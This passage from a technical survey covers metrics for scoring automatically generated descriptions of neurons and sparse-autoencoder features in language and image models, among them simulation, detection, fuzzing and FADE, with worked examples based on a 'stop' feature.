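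### Metrics that remain in use

The choice of inputs can make a good metric fail. Some simulation studies drew half of their test inputs from the strongest activations and half at random, partly to save money. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test. The reason is the same as in the sample of 40 "stop" texts, which had too few silent texts to expose a broad description. They suggest this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very well in simulation. Correcting for the uneven sampling would fix the problem.

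Evaluations that generate new images from a description usually label the generated images as containing the concept and all ordinary images as lacking it, though some ordinary images will contain it too. This leaves *c* with missing labels, so researchers tend to choose metrics that missing labels hardly affect. These metrics also hardly penalize descriptions that are too narrow. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons in image models, still reports mean activation difference and AUC, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports mean activation and AUC. Both also report a correlation from simulation, which is a reasonable safeguard.

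Recall is popular largely because it only requires judging inputs that activate the feature. Most other metrics also require judging inputs that don't, and for a rare concept nearly all of those judgements will be "no". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall with human raters and precision with generated inputs, then combining them into F1. They later worked on making crowd ratings cheaper and more accurate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025).

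### Units with a known concept

A good metric must pass the sanity tests, but passing them is not enough. The researchers therefore also tried the metrics on units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which detects one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description, more than a million in all, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the others. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives about 0.

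Correlation did best, averaging 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Precision and balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, even though both had failed a sanity test.

The gap is probably small because many of the wrong descriptions were easy to reject. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a wrong description names a different class, and even recall reached 0.999. The researchers then added broader categories to the candidates, along with 400 units that detected those categories. Recall fell to 0.08, since a broad category includes every image of the narrower class, while correlation fell only from almost 1 to 0.94. A poor metric can therefore score very well on a test where the wrong descriptions are unrelated to the right one.

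The same experiment gives some idea of how much errors in the concept vector matter. When *c* came from a model that matches images with text instead of from the dataset's own labels, the result for correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70. Free-text scoring usually depends on such model-generated labels. However, Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these comparisons, because output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units researchers want to understand.

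Cosine similarity passes both sanity tests but is still unsafe to use. The researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of units with known concepts. This shift doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it with a constant. Yet the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for correlation and the other metrics did not change. The researchers therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

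### How much data a score needs

A description can also score well by luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats finding a concept that fits a unit as the reverse of training a network to fit a human concept. Results about how well a classifier generalizes from its training data can therefore bound the error of a description's score.

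The error bound for precision is √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)), where *m* is the number of texts the description matches and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. Yan and colleagues call this measure recall because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the two names. At a 5% risk, the bound is 0.14 for "the word stop", which matches 100 texts, and 0.48 for "stop after won't", which matches only 8. The real error is usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but the second description's perfect precision on 8 texts is still weak evidence.

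Searching through many descriptions makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Dividing δ by the number of candidates makes the bound hold for all of them at once. With 1,000 candidates, the margin for a description that matches 100 texts grows from 0.14 to 0.23. Rare concepts also need more data, because a random sample contains few examples of them.

A precise score can still be uninformative. Accuracy fails both sanity tests, even though in simulations by Yan and colleagues it settled on its true value faster than any other metric, for both common and rare concepts.

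No metric can detect a description's errors on texts that are missing from the dataset. The description "stop after a negated verb" would have scored 1 on every measure in the "stop" table if the 1,000 texts had included none of the 10 like "can't stop". The sanity tests do not address this problem, because they randomly add and remove labels on inputs already in the dataset.

### Functions with a known description

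Researchers can also test the explainer by having it describe something whose correct description they already know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 string functions, and 275 synthetic modules that imitate parts of a language model.

Some of the modules imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. A language model receives a word and instructions to answer 1 if the word is related to a concept, such as road transport, and 0 if it is not. The module outputs the probability that the model answers 1. Other modules respond to either of two concepts, or map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some of these mappings have a built-in exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America.

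The explainer has to work out the function from its inputs and outputs. In one version it receives a fixed set of examples, as in most methods for describing neurons. In another it acts as an agent that chooses its own inputs and revises its hypothesis based on the results. For numeric and string functions, it also writes code, which the researchers compare with the real function on test inputs.

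One paper scores written descriptions of string functions and modules with a multiple-choice test. A second language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs belongs to the function. The two wrong pairs come from other functions of the same type, so guessing is right 33% of the time. When the scorer read correct descriptions, it chose the right pair at least 95% of the time, and its scores for individual modules agreed closely with those of human judges.

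GPT-4 was the best explainer in 2023, but as an agent it failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. On modules that respond to a concept, it scored 0.56 when it chose all the inputs and 0.89 when given a fixed set of examples. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a module that responds only to arachnids. These results are too old to show what current models can do, but the weaknesses they revealed in the scoring are still relevant.

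GPT-4's code reproduced the real outputs for only 23% of the string functions, while its written descriptions scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test. Part of this gap may arise because exact code is hard to write, but Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions can still do well on the test. If a module responds to road transport and the choices are "bus", "Athena" and "GPU", the description "transport" identifies "bus" as well as "road transport" does. As with the ImageNet classes, the wrong options are too different from the right one to reveal that a description is too broad.

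Mappings with exceptions showed the same problem. GPT-4 almost never found the exception and described these mappings much as it described the intact ones, yet its descriptions of them scored slightly higher. Only 2 of the 10 test questions for each function concerned the exception, so a description that left it out could still lead to correct answers on the other 8. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding more questions from the exceptional cases. That is easy in a benchmark whose designers put the exceptions there, but nobody knows in advance where a real unit's exceptions are.

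## Scoring by simulation

Vague descriptions can pass a multiple-choice test with three options. Simulation is stricter because the scorer has to use the description to predict the unit's activation on every token of a text. Bills and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in 2023. They used GPT-4 both to write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score them.

### From description to predicted activations

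The procedure has five steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text excerpts and keep those on which the neuron is most active. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method, the collection held 50,000 excerpts and the explainer worked from the top 20.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and have it write a short description.
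3. Give GPT-4 the description and a text without any activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token. In this role the model is called the simulator.
4. Calibrate the predictions, which means converting them to the neuron's own scale.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations, pooled over all the scoring texts. This is the simulation score.

In the third step, the researchers put the word "unknown" after each token and read off the probability the simulator assigns to each number in that position. The prediction is the average of the numbers weighted by these probabilities, so a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10 gives a prediction of 4. This lets the simulator process a whole text in one pass instead of writing out its answers one by one.

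Here is a made-up case with the "stop" feature, treating each word as one token.

| | We | won't | stop | so | don't | stop | now | please |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 1.75 and 2.25. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 70.5, and the squared deviations add up to 75.5 for the real activations and 81.5 for the predictions. The correlation is 70.5 / √(75.5 × 81.5), or about 0.90.

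The 4 predicted for "don't" is a false alarm. Without it, the correlation would be 0.99, so this one moderate mistake lowers the score by 0.09. If the simulator had predicted 9 there, as it did for the first "stop", the score would have fallen to 0.65. If it had avoided the false alarm but missed the second "stop" by predicting 0, the score would have been 0.77.

Calibration doesn't affect these scores, because a correlation stays the same when every prediction is doubled or raised by a constant. It matters when researchers want to replace the real activations with the predictions. The best straight-line fit in this example multiplies each prediction by 0.87 and subtracts 0.20, which turns the prediction of 9 into about 7.6. After this adjustment, the predictions explain 81% of the variance in the real activations, which is the square of the correlation. By the same rule, a simulation score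 of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variance.

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test that did make this substitution, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, ran the rest of the network, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its mean activation:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the mean activation)

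A score of 1 means the output did not change, and 0 means the simulation was no better than a constant. The test was resource-intensive, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation. Atkinson and Feucht report that correlation was a reasonable proxy. The researchers also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case the descriptions helped GPT-4 in ways that no human reader could follow.

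### Top-activating texts, random texts and mixtures

The same description can get very different scores on different texts. Scores on random texts measure how well a description fits a unit's ordinary behavior, but most units are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no activations, which leaves the correlation undefined. Top-activating texts avoid that problem but contain few of the cases where a broad description goes wrong. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, from a mixture of the two. OpenAI's released data for each neuron include top-activating texts, random texts and samples from different parts of the activation range, so other researchers can choose which to use.

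The three descriptions of the "stop" feature show the effect. The table uses the 1,000 texts from the previous section and assumes that each is 20 tokens long, that "stop" occurs at most once in each, and that the simulator applies each description perfectly. One of the random texts in the mixture contains "bus stop".

| Scoring texts | "the word stop" | "stop after won't" | "stop after a negated verb" |
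|---|---|---|---|
| 10 top-activating | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 10 top-activating and 10 random | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| All 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The narrow description's score hardly changes because its misses occur in the active texts, which every set includes. The two broad descriptions' scores fall only when there are enough silent texts to reveal their mistakes. A high score on top-activating texts therefore means that the description picks out the right tokens within those texts, but it is weak evidence that the unit is silent elsewhere.

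### The GPT-2 results

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Bills and colleagues took 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior. They found most of these neurons not very interesting. Even the high scores were not very reassuring, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later measured a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 on a selection of the best-scoring neurons.

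A score may be low because the description is wrong, because the neuron has no short description, or because the simulator applies a good description badly. GPT-4 was worse than people at both describing and simulating neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance.

One experiment suggests that the neurons were a large part of the problem. The researchers started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, and simulated its activations from the description. They then held the predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, and repeated the process. The final directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. A direction adjusted to fit its description should score well, so the result does not show that GPT-2 uses these directions.

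Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores also rose slowly with the size of the explainer model, but fell sharply as the model being explained grew. These results are from 2023 and don't show how well current models would do. The score is still in use. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) splits a neuron's activations into several distinct meanings, revises the description of each, and judges the result by its correlation with the real activations.

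### Rank correlation for dictionary features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, adapted simulation to sparse autoencoders. They trained dictionaries on a one-layer language model and used Anthropic's Claude 2 as both explainer and simulator. A dictionary feature is inactive on most random texts, so they argued that a mixture of top-activating and random texts mainly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. A description could therefore score well while being wrong about every weaker activation. They had seen many neurons that seemed to respond to one concept at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones.

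Their scoring set had 60 excerpts of nine tokens each, for a total of 540 predictions. Six excerpts came from the top of the feature's activation range, 24 from twelve lower intervals and 10 from random text. The other 20 contained the tokens that activated the feature most strongly, but in other contexts. For the "stop" feature, this group would include texts like "we met at the bus stop", which would show that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad.

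Bricken and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before correlating. This rewards the simulator for putting activations in the right order, whatever their size. In the eight-token example, changing the false alarm from 4 to 1 would leave the Spearman correlation at 0.875, since the ranks would be the same, but would raise the ordinary correlation from 0.90 to 0.98. In their results, the two measures gave almost identical distributions of scores. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, the correlation was undefined and they recorded a zero.

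Half of the excerpts came from the feature's activation range, a far higher share than in ordinary text. The researchers tried to correct for this by weighting each excerpt according to how common such text is. Their features were typically active on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million tokens, so almost all the weight went to the random excerpts, and many features' scores dropped close to zero. When a feature is this rare, even a low rate of false matches greatly reduces the score. If a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 and its description matches all of these, plus 1 in every 1,000 of the other tokens, only about 9% of the matches are correct and the correlation is about 0.30.

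Bricken and colleagues saw this as a drawback because it favors overly restrictive descriptions and penalizes even a tiny rate of false alarms. That penalty seems fair if readers are meant to learn from the description when the feature is active. The weighted scores' heavy dependence on ten random excerpts, or 90 tokens, is a better reason to distrust them.

Features scored much better than neurons in the unweighted test. But when the researchers shuffled the language model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model, its features had a higher median score than those from the original model. Many of them responded to a single token wherever it appeared, which is easy to describe and simulate. A simulation score partly measures how simple a unit is, so a high average does not show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

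### Simulators trained for the purpose

Simulation with a large prompted model is expensive. EleutherAI estimated the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research group Transluce reduced the cost by training a small model solely for simulation. They described all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron got two descriptions because these neurons can have strongly negative as well as positive activations. The total cost was about 4.6 cents per neuron.

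Their simulator was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to take a description and a text and output an activation from 0 to 10 at each token. The ideal training data would have paired real activations with accurate descriptions, but the project was still trying to produce those, so the researchers trained the simulator in two stages. They first trained one on randomly chosen descriptions from the explainer, good and bad. They used it to rank several descriptions of each neuron in a new sample, then trained a second simulator on the highest-ranked ones.

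The explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one with the highest simulation score was selected. The simulator scored each candidate on 20 top-activating texts and 5 random ones, which were included to penalize broad descriptions. For one neuron, whose top texts included capitalized legal English, Russian and Italian, candidates such as "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored close to zero. The selected description, a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ", scored 0.86. Several of the rejected descriptions sound more like concepts, and a reader judging by plausibility might well have preferred one of them.

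Choi and colleagues also compared their automatic descriptions with a human expert's on 100 neurons. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could check scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, so some of the gap may come from the larger number of automatic attempts. Choosing the best of 25 descriptions could inflate their scores on the texts used to select them. The comparison used fresh texts, on which the selected descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on average.

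A simulator trained on real activations may learn patterns that link a description's wording to a neuron's behavior but mean nothing to a human reader. To check for this, Choi and colleagues rescored both sets of descriptions with the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted in the original way and did not fine-tune. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but only by 0.38 to 0.34.

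The same descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another. A simulation score depends on both the description and the simulator, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the simulator, the texts and the sampling all match. Choi and colleagues give the average in the GPT-2 work as 0.151, and they caution that differences in the model and the texts could explain some of the gap between that average and their own results.

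### Wrong descriptions that simulation misses

Simulation is good at catching a description that names the wrong token or topic, because the predicted activations are in the wrong places. It also catches a description that is too broad, as long as the scoring texts include cases where the description applies but the unit doesn't activate. Choi and colleagues found that some neurons described as being about the Bible also activated on unrelated texts. Their scoring texts were mostly top-activating, so these weaker activations had little effect on the scores.

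A description can also name something that accompanies the real trigger. Suppose a unit is active on any four-digit number beginning with 19, and its description is "years of the twentieth century". If every such number in the scoring texts is a year, the description predicts the activations perfectly. Only a text like "the farm has 1950 sheep" would reveal the mistake. For this reason, Bills and colleagues expected that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

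Simulation does not test claims about a unit's effect on the output. In an example from Bills and colleagues, a neuron that is active on periods could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. Both descriptions predict the same activations and would get the same score. Ablation scoring would not separate them either, even though it intervenes on the network by inserting the predicted activations. If these are correct, the output stays the same, regardless of the purpose stated in the description.

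Bricken and colleagues separately tested whether descriptions predict a feature's effect on the model's output. They gave Claude a feature's description and a list of tokens, half of them among those the feature made most likely to come next and half random, and asked it which ones the feature would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. For features from the shuffled model, which had scored higher than the real ones on predicted activations, Claude did no better than chance.

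## Scoring by recognition and by newly written inputs

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, although a dictionary feature is inactive on nearly all of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind EleutherAI's pipeline, argued that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier, letting a reader tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. It introduced four tests of this ability, all of which take less compute than simulation.

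### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embeddings

In detection, a language model receives a description and five texts in shuffled order, and labels each text 1 if the description fits it and 0 if not. The description's score is the model's accuracy. The model doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature, so a description can score well even if it is right about the kind of text but wrong about the word.

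Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the right words in a text. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether every marked token fits the description. For the "stop" feature, "the rain won't «stop»" is marked correctly and "the «rain» won't stop" is marked incorrectly.

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer a question. A language model computes the probability of a text twice, once after the description and once after the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". The information value of the description for that text is

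log *p*(text | description) − log *p*(text | placeholder).

If the log-probability rises from −60 to −55, the value is 5. A good description should help the model more with texts that activate the feature than with texts that don't, so the score is the AUC of these information values.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the description and each text into vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. The score is again the AUC, computed from this similarity instead of the information value.

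Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for everything except embeddings.

| Test | What the scorer sees | What it returns | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | description and whole texts | yes or no for each text | accuracy | $588 |
| Fuzzing | description and texts with marked tokens | yes or no for each marking | accuracy | $676 |
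| Surprisal | each text after the description and after a placeholder | two probabilities | AUC | below simulation |
| Embedding | description and texts | similarities | AUC | about $50 |
| Simulation, one pass per text | description and text | an activation for every token | correlation | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | description and text | an activation for every token | correlation | $18,700 |

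Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation, and fuzzing about a fifth. This form of simulation needs probabilities that providers of the leading closed models did not release, so researchers using those models had to simulate token by token.

The savings allow a broader sample. Paulo and colleagues scored over 500 features, each on 100 texts that did not activate it and 100 that did, with ten of the latter from each tenth of the activation range. For one feature, an explainer that saw only the strongest examples wrote about buffers, things that separate or protect. An explainer that saw examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The second description sounds less like a concept, but it raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93, a difference that a test on the strongest examples alone would have missed.

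The wider range of examples doesn't always help the explainer. For a feature about food and leftovers, the wider range led the explainer to write a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest examples led to a description that scored 0.89.

The tests often disagree. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Fuzzing correlates most strongly because simulating a rarely active feature mostly means finding the few tokens where it is active.

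One description, beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. The scorer accepted marked verbs such as "is needed", but the description was too vague about context to show which texts would activate the feature. A description of web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognize a marked address but could not predict which part of it would activate the feature.

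Embedding scoring has trouble with grammatical features. A description mentioning logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding. The simulation scorer correctly picked out the word "plus". A sentence like "Plus my potato bread I made on the ANZAC Day" fits a description of conjunctions but has little in common with it.

### Random texts and near misses

Detection scores depend heavily on which non-activating texts are used. Researchers usually draw these texts at random, which makes them easy to reject. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random non-activating text is unlikely to contain the token that activates the feature. The test then can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in one context.

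A near miss is a silent text that resembles an active one. For the "stop" feature, "we met at the bus stop" is a near miss, but a recipe for soup is not. The table shows detection applied to the 1,000 texts from the earlier examples, assuming that the scorer follows each description perfectly and that active and silent texts carry equal weight.

| Silent texts | "the word stop" | "stop after won't" | "stop after a negated verb" |
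|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Only those containing "stop" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Only those like "I can't stop laughing" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The description "the word stop" looks excellent when the silent texts are random, but it does no better than guessing when they are near misses. "Stop after won't" gets the same score in both cases because all its mistakes are on active texts. The most convincing description, "stop after a negated verb", fails only when the silent texts include the exception it omits.

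When active and silent texts carry equal weight, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which failed Oikarinen and colleagues' extra labels test for the same reason.

Finding near misses is harder than drawing random texts. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate other features with similar directions, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions could not be used to tell such features apart. They did not measure how much using these texts would lower scores. Near misses make the score a poor estimate of how often a description is wrong on ordinary text, so it makes sense to report scores for both near misses and random texts.

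*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, uses detection alongside tests of probing, unlearning and feature absorption. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the protocol:

1. Select windows of 21 tokens for each feature: 12 around its highest activations, 7 drawn in proportion to activation from the weaker ones, and 10 at random.
2. Give the explainer 10 windows from the first group and 5 from the second.
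3. Give the scorer the description and the remaining 14 windows in shuffled order, and have it pick out the active ones.
4. Count a window as active if the feature exceeds 1% of its highest activation anywhere in it, and compute the scorer's accuracy.

Ten of the 14 scoring windows are random, so a scorer that always answered "no" would usually be right about 71% of the time. If each "stop" text were one window, the explanation "the word stop" would score 0.94 on average and "stop after won't" would score 0.82, whereas correlation ranked "stop after won't" higher. "The word stop" would get a perfect score in about 43% of samples, because none of the ten random windows would be a text that it wrongly matches.

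Tests like these remain in use. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) checks descriptions against random negatives and reports F1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used 10 active and 10 silent texts for each of 100 neurons and reports an average accuracy of 0.866, which is 43% higher than for an ordinary model with similar training loss. The gap suggests that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe, but the 0.866 alone does not show the descriptions are narrow enough. Comparing such figures across studies is also risky. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which scores both detection and fuzzing by AUC, concludes that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in scores.

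### Writing new inputs from the description

Researchers can also use the description to create inputs and see whether the unit responds. *CoSy* does this for image networks, because natural images that isolate a concept such as polka dots are hard to collect. A text-to-image model generates a set of images from the description, and researchers compare the neuron's activations on these images with those on a control set of natural images. If a neuron produces a grid of activations, CoSy first combines them into one number per image.

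According to *LINE*, CoSy reports the AUC, which measures how reliably the generated images activate the neuron, and the mean activation difference, which measures how much more strongly they activate it.

The "stop" feature shows that this method can catch descriptions that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. Suppose a language model writes new texts for each description, and they resemble the ordinary texts that the description matches. The feature would be active on all the texts written for "stop after won't", two-thirds of those for "stop after a negated verb", and a fifth of those for "the word stop". Compared with random texts, the AUCs would be about 0.99, 0.82 and 0.59. The narrowest description now scores highest because the model writes no texts for it that activate the feature but don't fit the description, such as "Please don't stop now".

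### FADE's four measures

A low score may mean that the description is bad or that the unit has no simple description. To tell these cases apart, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined generated texts with recognition and an intervention. A language model writes texts and rates how clearly texts express the described concept. The four measures are:

- **Clarity** compares the unit's activations on texts written from the description with its activations on random natural texts. The formula is |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.
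- **Responsiveness** uses natural texts from different parts of the activation range. The model rates each as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Researchers discard the 1s and apply the same formula to the unit's activations on the other two groups.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations occur only on the concept. It is the average precision, Σ (*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₋₁) *p*ⱼ. At each activation threshold *j*, *p*ⱼ is the share of texts above the threshold that contain the concept, and *r*ⱼ is the share of all concept texts that lie above it.
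- **Faithfulness** measures how far changing the unit's activation can increase the concept in the model's output. If *R*₀ is the share of outputs containing the concept with the unit set to zero, and *R* is the highest share at any other setting, the score is (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀), or 0 if there is no increase.

A rise from 10% to 40% of outputs would give a faithfulness score of 0.33. The term is used more narrowly here than in general, since a description can assign a unit some other role. The name "purity" can also confuse readers, because FADE treats the unit as a classifier for the concept, so *p*ⱼ is closer to a description's recall than to its precision.

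One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated the feature did mention belts. Clarity was low because texts written about belts in general did not activate it. The feature itself was good, but the description was too broad and would probably still have scored well on detection with random texts.

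For another feature, the description captured the main concept but purity was low. Puri and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature is polysemantic. This conclusion is less certain than in the "belt" case, because their framework allows a description to list several unrelated concepts, and low purity may mean only that the description left some of them out.

They scored 1,000 random units from one layer of each model, using their own descriptions for this comparison. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.67 for clarity and 0.61 for purity, while dictionary features averaged 0.57 and 0.69. The dictionary features had fewer unrelated triggers but were harder to describe exactly. Expanding the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered clarity to 0.46, perhaps because each feature then stood for a finer distinction.

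FADE also exposed a weakness in simulation scores. Among Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons, the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues' descriptions had much higher responsiveness and purity, with slightly lower clarity. However, they had used FADE to improve their prompts, which gave their descriptions an advantage on its measures.

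GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1. Discarding the 1s, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also does, removes the least reliable ratings but may also remove the borderline texts most likely to expose an imprecise description.

### Goodfire's descriptions of neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested one set of neuron descriptions in several ways. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. The researchers argue that neurons are much easier to interpret than most in the field had assumed.

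They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes", each a distinct role for the neuron. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons.

The undated post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes such an agent from a separate project on dictionary features. The agent collects strong and weaker examples, forms a hypothesis, and writes texts that should and should not activate the feature. The texts that should not activate it can reveal near misses before the agent settles on a description. The agent can also change the feature's activation to check its effects, then score and revise the description. Running it costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, compared with about $0.046 per neuron for Choi and colleagues'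 method.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by detection, in which a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate against random text. Paulo and colleagues had measured median detection accuracies of only 53% to 59% for neurons in two other models, although the scoring texts and explainers also differed. The 95% is strong evidence that the descriptions carry information about the neurons, but weaker evidence that they are precise, because the description "the word stop" would score 96% on a balanced test with random texts.

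The simulation test is stricter. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the test measures how much of that damage the simulated activations can repair. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Much like Bills and colleagues' ablation scoring, this test gives more weight to mistakes that affect the model's predictions than to harmless ones.

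For input synthesis, the judge used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. It is hard to write such texts from a description of the wrong trigger, but a description of only one of several triggers could be enough.

The researchers also tested mode classification, which concerns a neuron's different roles. One of their neurons has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could do well in the other three tests, since few of the active examples would be about tornadoes and the judge would never need to write a tornado text. Testing the modes separately could show that the description leaves out tornadoes.

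The case for these descriptions depends on weak activations being unimportant. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

This may not apply as well to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Models in the Gemma 3 family had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's test, which also left an always-active expert untouched. Descriptions limited to the strongest activations would leave out more of what matters in those models.

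The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major reason to interpret models is to anticipate their behavior in unexpected situations. Random text from a familiar corpus contains few such situations.

### Which errors each test exposes

The tests catch different mistakes, even with a scorer that applies every description correctly.

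| Error in the description | Detection with random texts | Detection with near misses | Fuzzing | Newly written inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | rarely | yes, if the near misses include the exception | only if it marks the right word in the wrong context | yes |
| Too narrow | yes, if the active texts are varied | yes, if the active texts are varied | yes, if the active texts are varied | no |
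| Right kind of text, wrong word | rarely | sometimes | yes | usually |
| Wrong claim about the effect on the output | no | no | no | no |

Newly written inputs work well with detection on varied active texts, because the first catches descriptions that are too broad and the second catches those that are too narrow. Fuzzing also tests whether the description identifies the exact word that activates the feature. Combining two versions of detection that both use random texts helps much less, since they share the same weakness.

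Detecting the last error requires testing what the unit does, as FADE's faithfulness measure does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, generated with Choi and colleagues' method, does not mention John.

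## How a score can be high when the description is wrong or unread

The scoring methods described so far depend on the scorer basing its answers on the description. But the way software builds the test items can give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such giveaways by scoring public test items with simple rules that ignore both the description and the words of the text.

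### Counting the marks

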